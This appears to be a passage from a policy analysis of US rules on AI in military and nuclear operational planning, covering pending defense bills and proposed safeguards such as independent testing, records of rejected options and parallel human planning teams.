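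The House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would instead make the Pentagon write new rules for AI systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence operational decisions associated with the employment of force". These would include systems used for operational planning, target development and weaponeering (choosing a weapon and how to use it). On a plain reading this includes software for nuclear options, although the committee's summary does not mention nuclear weapons. Clark told Air & Space Forces Magazine that extending the rules this far would be a "big change". The bill's weakness is that the Pentagon would write most of the details itself.

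The House passed its version of the defense act 216 to 212 in July, according to ExchangeMonitor's *NDAA advances on party lines with nuclear amendments attached* (2026). The House and Senate still had to agree on the same text before these provisions could become law.

| Text | Date | Legal force | What it covers | Does it cover the preparation of options? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Posture Review | 2022 | Government policy | Actions "critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions | Partly, but sets no standard for the work |
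| Defense act for 2025, section 1638 | December 2024 | Law, but only a statement of policy | Human actions "in execution of" the president's decisions | No, and it welcomes AI in planning |
| Biden–Xi statement | November 2024 | Political promise | "The decision to use nuclear weapons" | No |
| Slotkin's bill | March 2026 | Proposal | "Launching or detonating a nuclear weapon" | No |
| Gillibrand's bill | June 2026 | Proposal | "Selection of targets for" a nuclear weapon, as well as its launch | Yes |
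| House committee's defense act for 2027 | June 2026 | Proposal | AI that would "materially influence" decisions about using force | Yes, but the Pentagon would write the rules |
| Senate committee's defense act for 2027 | June 2026 | Proposal | The "decision to initiate the launch or detonation" | The nuclear ban does not, though general rules on military AI might |

The defense act for fiscal year 2026, which is already law, addresses AI more generally. It creates a committee of senior officials to forecast AI's development and plan for its risks, according to Lawfare, an online publication on national security law. The act also includes a framework for assessing and overseeing AI models, according to the Institute for Law & AI. The effect of these measures on nuclear planning depends on how the Pentagon applies them.

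Meanwhile, the executive branch was loosening other limits. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a policy requiring companies to allow the military "any lawful use" of their AI. Liang reports that the Pentagon took coercive action against the AI company Anthropic in February and March because it refused to drop its restrictions on fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. On 5 June President Trump ordered the Pentagon to rewrite its directive on autonomous weapons. If companies cannot set their own limits, the limits have to come from the law, and the existing law on AI and nuclear weapons encourages the use of AI in planning.

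### What a launch rule leaves out

In the earlier example of missiles in tunnels, a requirement to document assumptions might have helped the president, because a reviewer could have asked why the software discarded every option with less than a 0.8 chance of destroying the missiles. A rule about launching would not have helped, because the software had already hidden the conventional attack.

A president's approval could also cover later choices made by machines. Vaddi imagines a president approving "option 1A", after which autonomous weapons already in the region find and attack the individual targets. The president would have made the original decision without approving each attack. American nuclear weapons cannot operate this way today. McGuire thinks the first use of a nuclear weapon must be a human decision, but expects leaders to delegate many later decisions, perhaps some of them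 to AI. A promise that a human will decide on the first launch would therefore offer little protection against the rapid retargeting that planners have long wanted for the later stages of a war.

One argument against banning AI from planning altogether is that better analysis could identify a smaller weapon or a conventional alternative. William Bender, a retired general and former Air Force chief information officer, supports oversight but worries that officials would be slow to loosen restrictions as the technology improved. A ban would also need a clear definition of AI. Gillibrand's bill takes its definition from a 2020 law. If that definition is broad enough to include programs like QUICK, the bill's requirements would cover a kind of software planners have used for decades.

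### Safeguards for planning software

Independent testing is the most developed proposal. The *RAIDA One Pager* (2026) from the office of Senator Coons assigns the work to the Pentagon's director of operational testing, who would test AI systems before the military used them and monitor them afterward. Testers could give a planning tool false reports, outdated target locations and contradictory guidance to see whether it detected them. Rare faults would take many tests to find. If a fault ruins one plan in 1,000, a hundred test plans have only about a 10 percent chance of revealing it, and testers would need about 3,000 for a 95 percent chance. They would also have to repeat the tests after major updates. Yet Liang reports that the Pentagon's budget request would cut the testing office's funds by two-thirds.

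The Federation of American Scientists recommends a standard risk assessment for AI used in nuclear command systems and in maintaining the stockpile. Under its proposal, *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration*, STRATCOM and other agencies would write the assessment together and apply stricter oversight where a failure could directly cause escalation. If the assessment were extended to planning software, officials could compare tools using the same questions. Neither testing nor a risk assessment could show whether an enemy would treat a particular strike as limited.

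A record of discarded options would reveal errors that testers had not thought of. Gillibrand's requirement for logs and the Senate committee's requirement for records of target selection could both support this if they covered the options the software rejected. During a crisis, leaders would need only the short version described earlier, with the best option each rule removed. Staff could study the full record after exercises. The record would have to be extremely secret, since an enemy who stole it would learn what American planners thought they could not do. It also could not include options the software never generated.

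Software could also display the assumptions behind its ranking. Listing all of them would overwhelm the reader, so the display should start with those most likely to change the result. Suppose option A has a 0.84 chance of destroying a mobile launcher that has stayed in place and no chance if it has moved, while option B has a 0.75 chance either way. Option A is better only if the chance that the launcher has stayed in place is above about 89 percent. An adviser who saw that threshold would know what to check with the intelligence staff. The extra calculations would take little time, but leaders might find it harder to choose when the screen showed how uncertain each result was. The display would also omit any assumption the designers did not realize they were making.

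A small team could prepare a separate plan without seeing the software's options. This is the best protection against a poor set of options, because people might suggest a concession or a delay that the software was not designed to consider. Suppose the software misses the best option in 10 percent of crises and the team misses it in 20 percent. If their errors are independent, both will miss it in only 2 percent. But if false intelligence misleads both in 5 percent of crises, both will miss it in at least 5 percent. The team would therefore need some intelligence sources of its own. It would also need people who could still plan without the software. The Senate's draft act would require a study of how AI affects essential military skills. Keeping those skills would mean paying experienced planners to do work that a machine could do faster.

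Time for review makes all of these safeguards more useful, but it is the hardest to protect. Correll warned in August 2026 that adversaries could use AI to "support targeting in ways that compress decision timelines and increase escalation risks", according to Breaking Defense's *‘No such thing as a regional conflict anymore,’ STRATCOM chief says*. A commander who expects this will want to shorten the review. How much a delay matters depends on the target. A six-hour review could halve the chance of destroying a mobile launcher, as in the earlier example of an outdated report, but would make almost no difference to an attack on a factory or an airfield. Planners could also review the software's rules and values in peacetime, then use the time they have in a crisis to check the latest intelligence and any recently changed rules.
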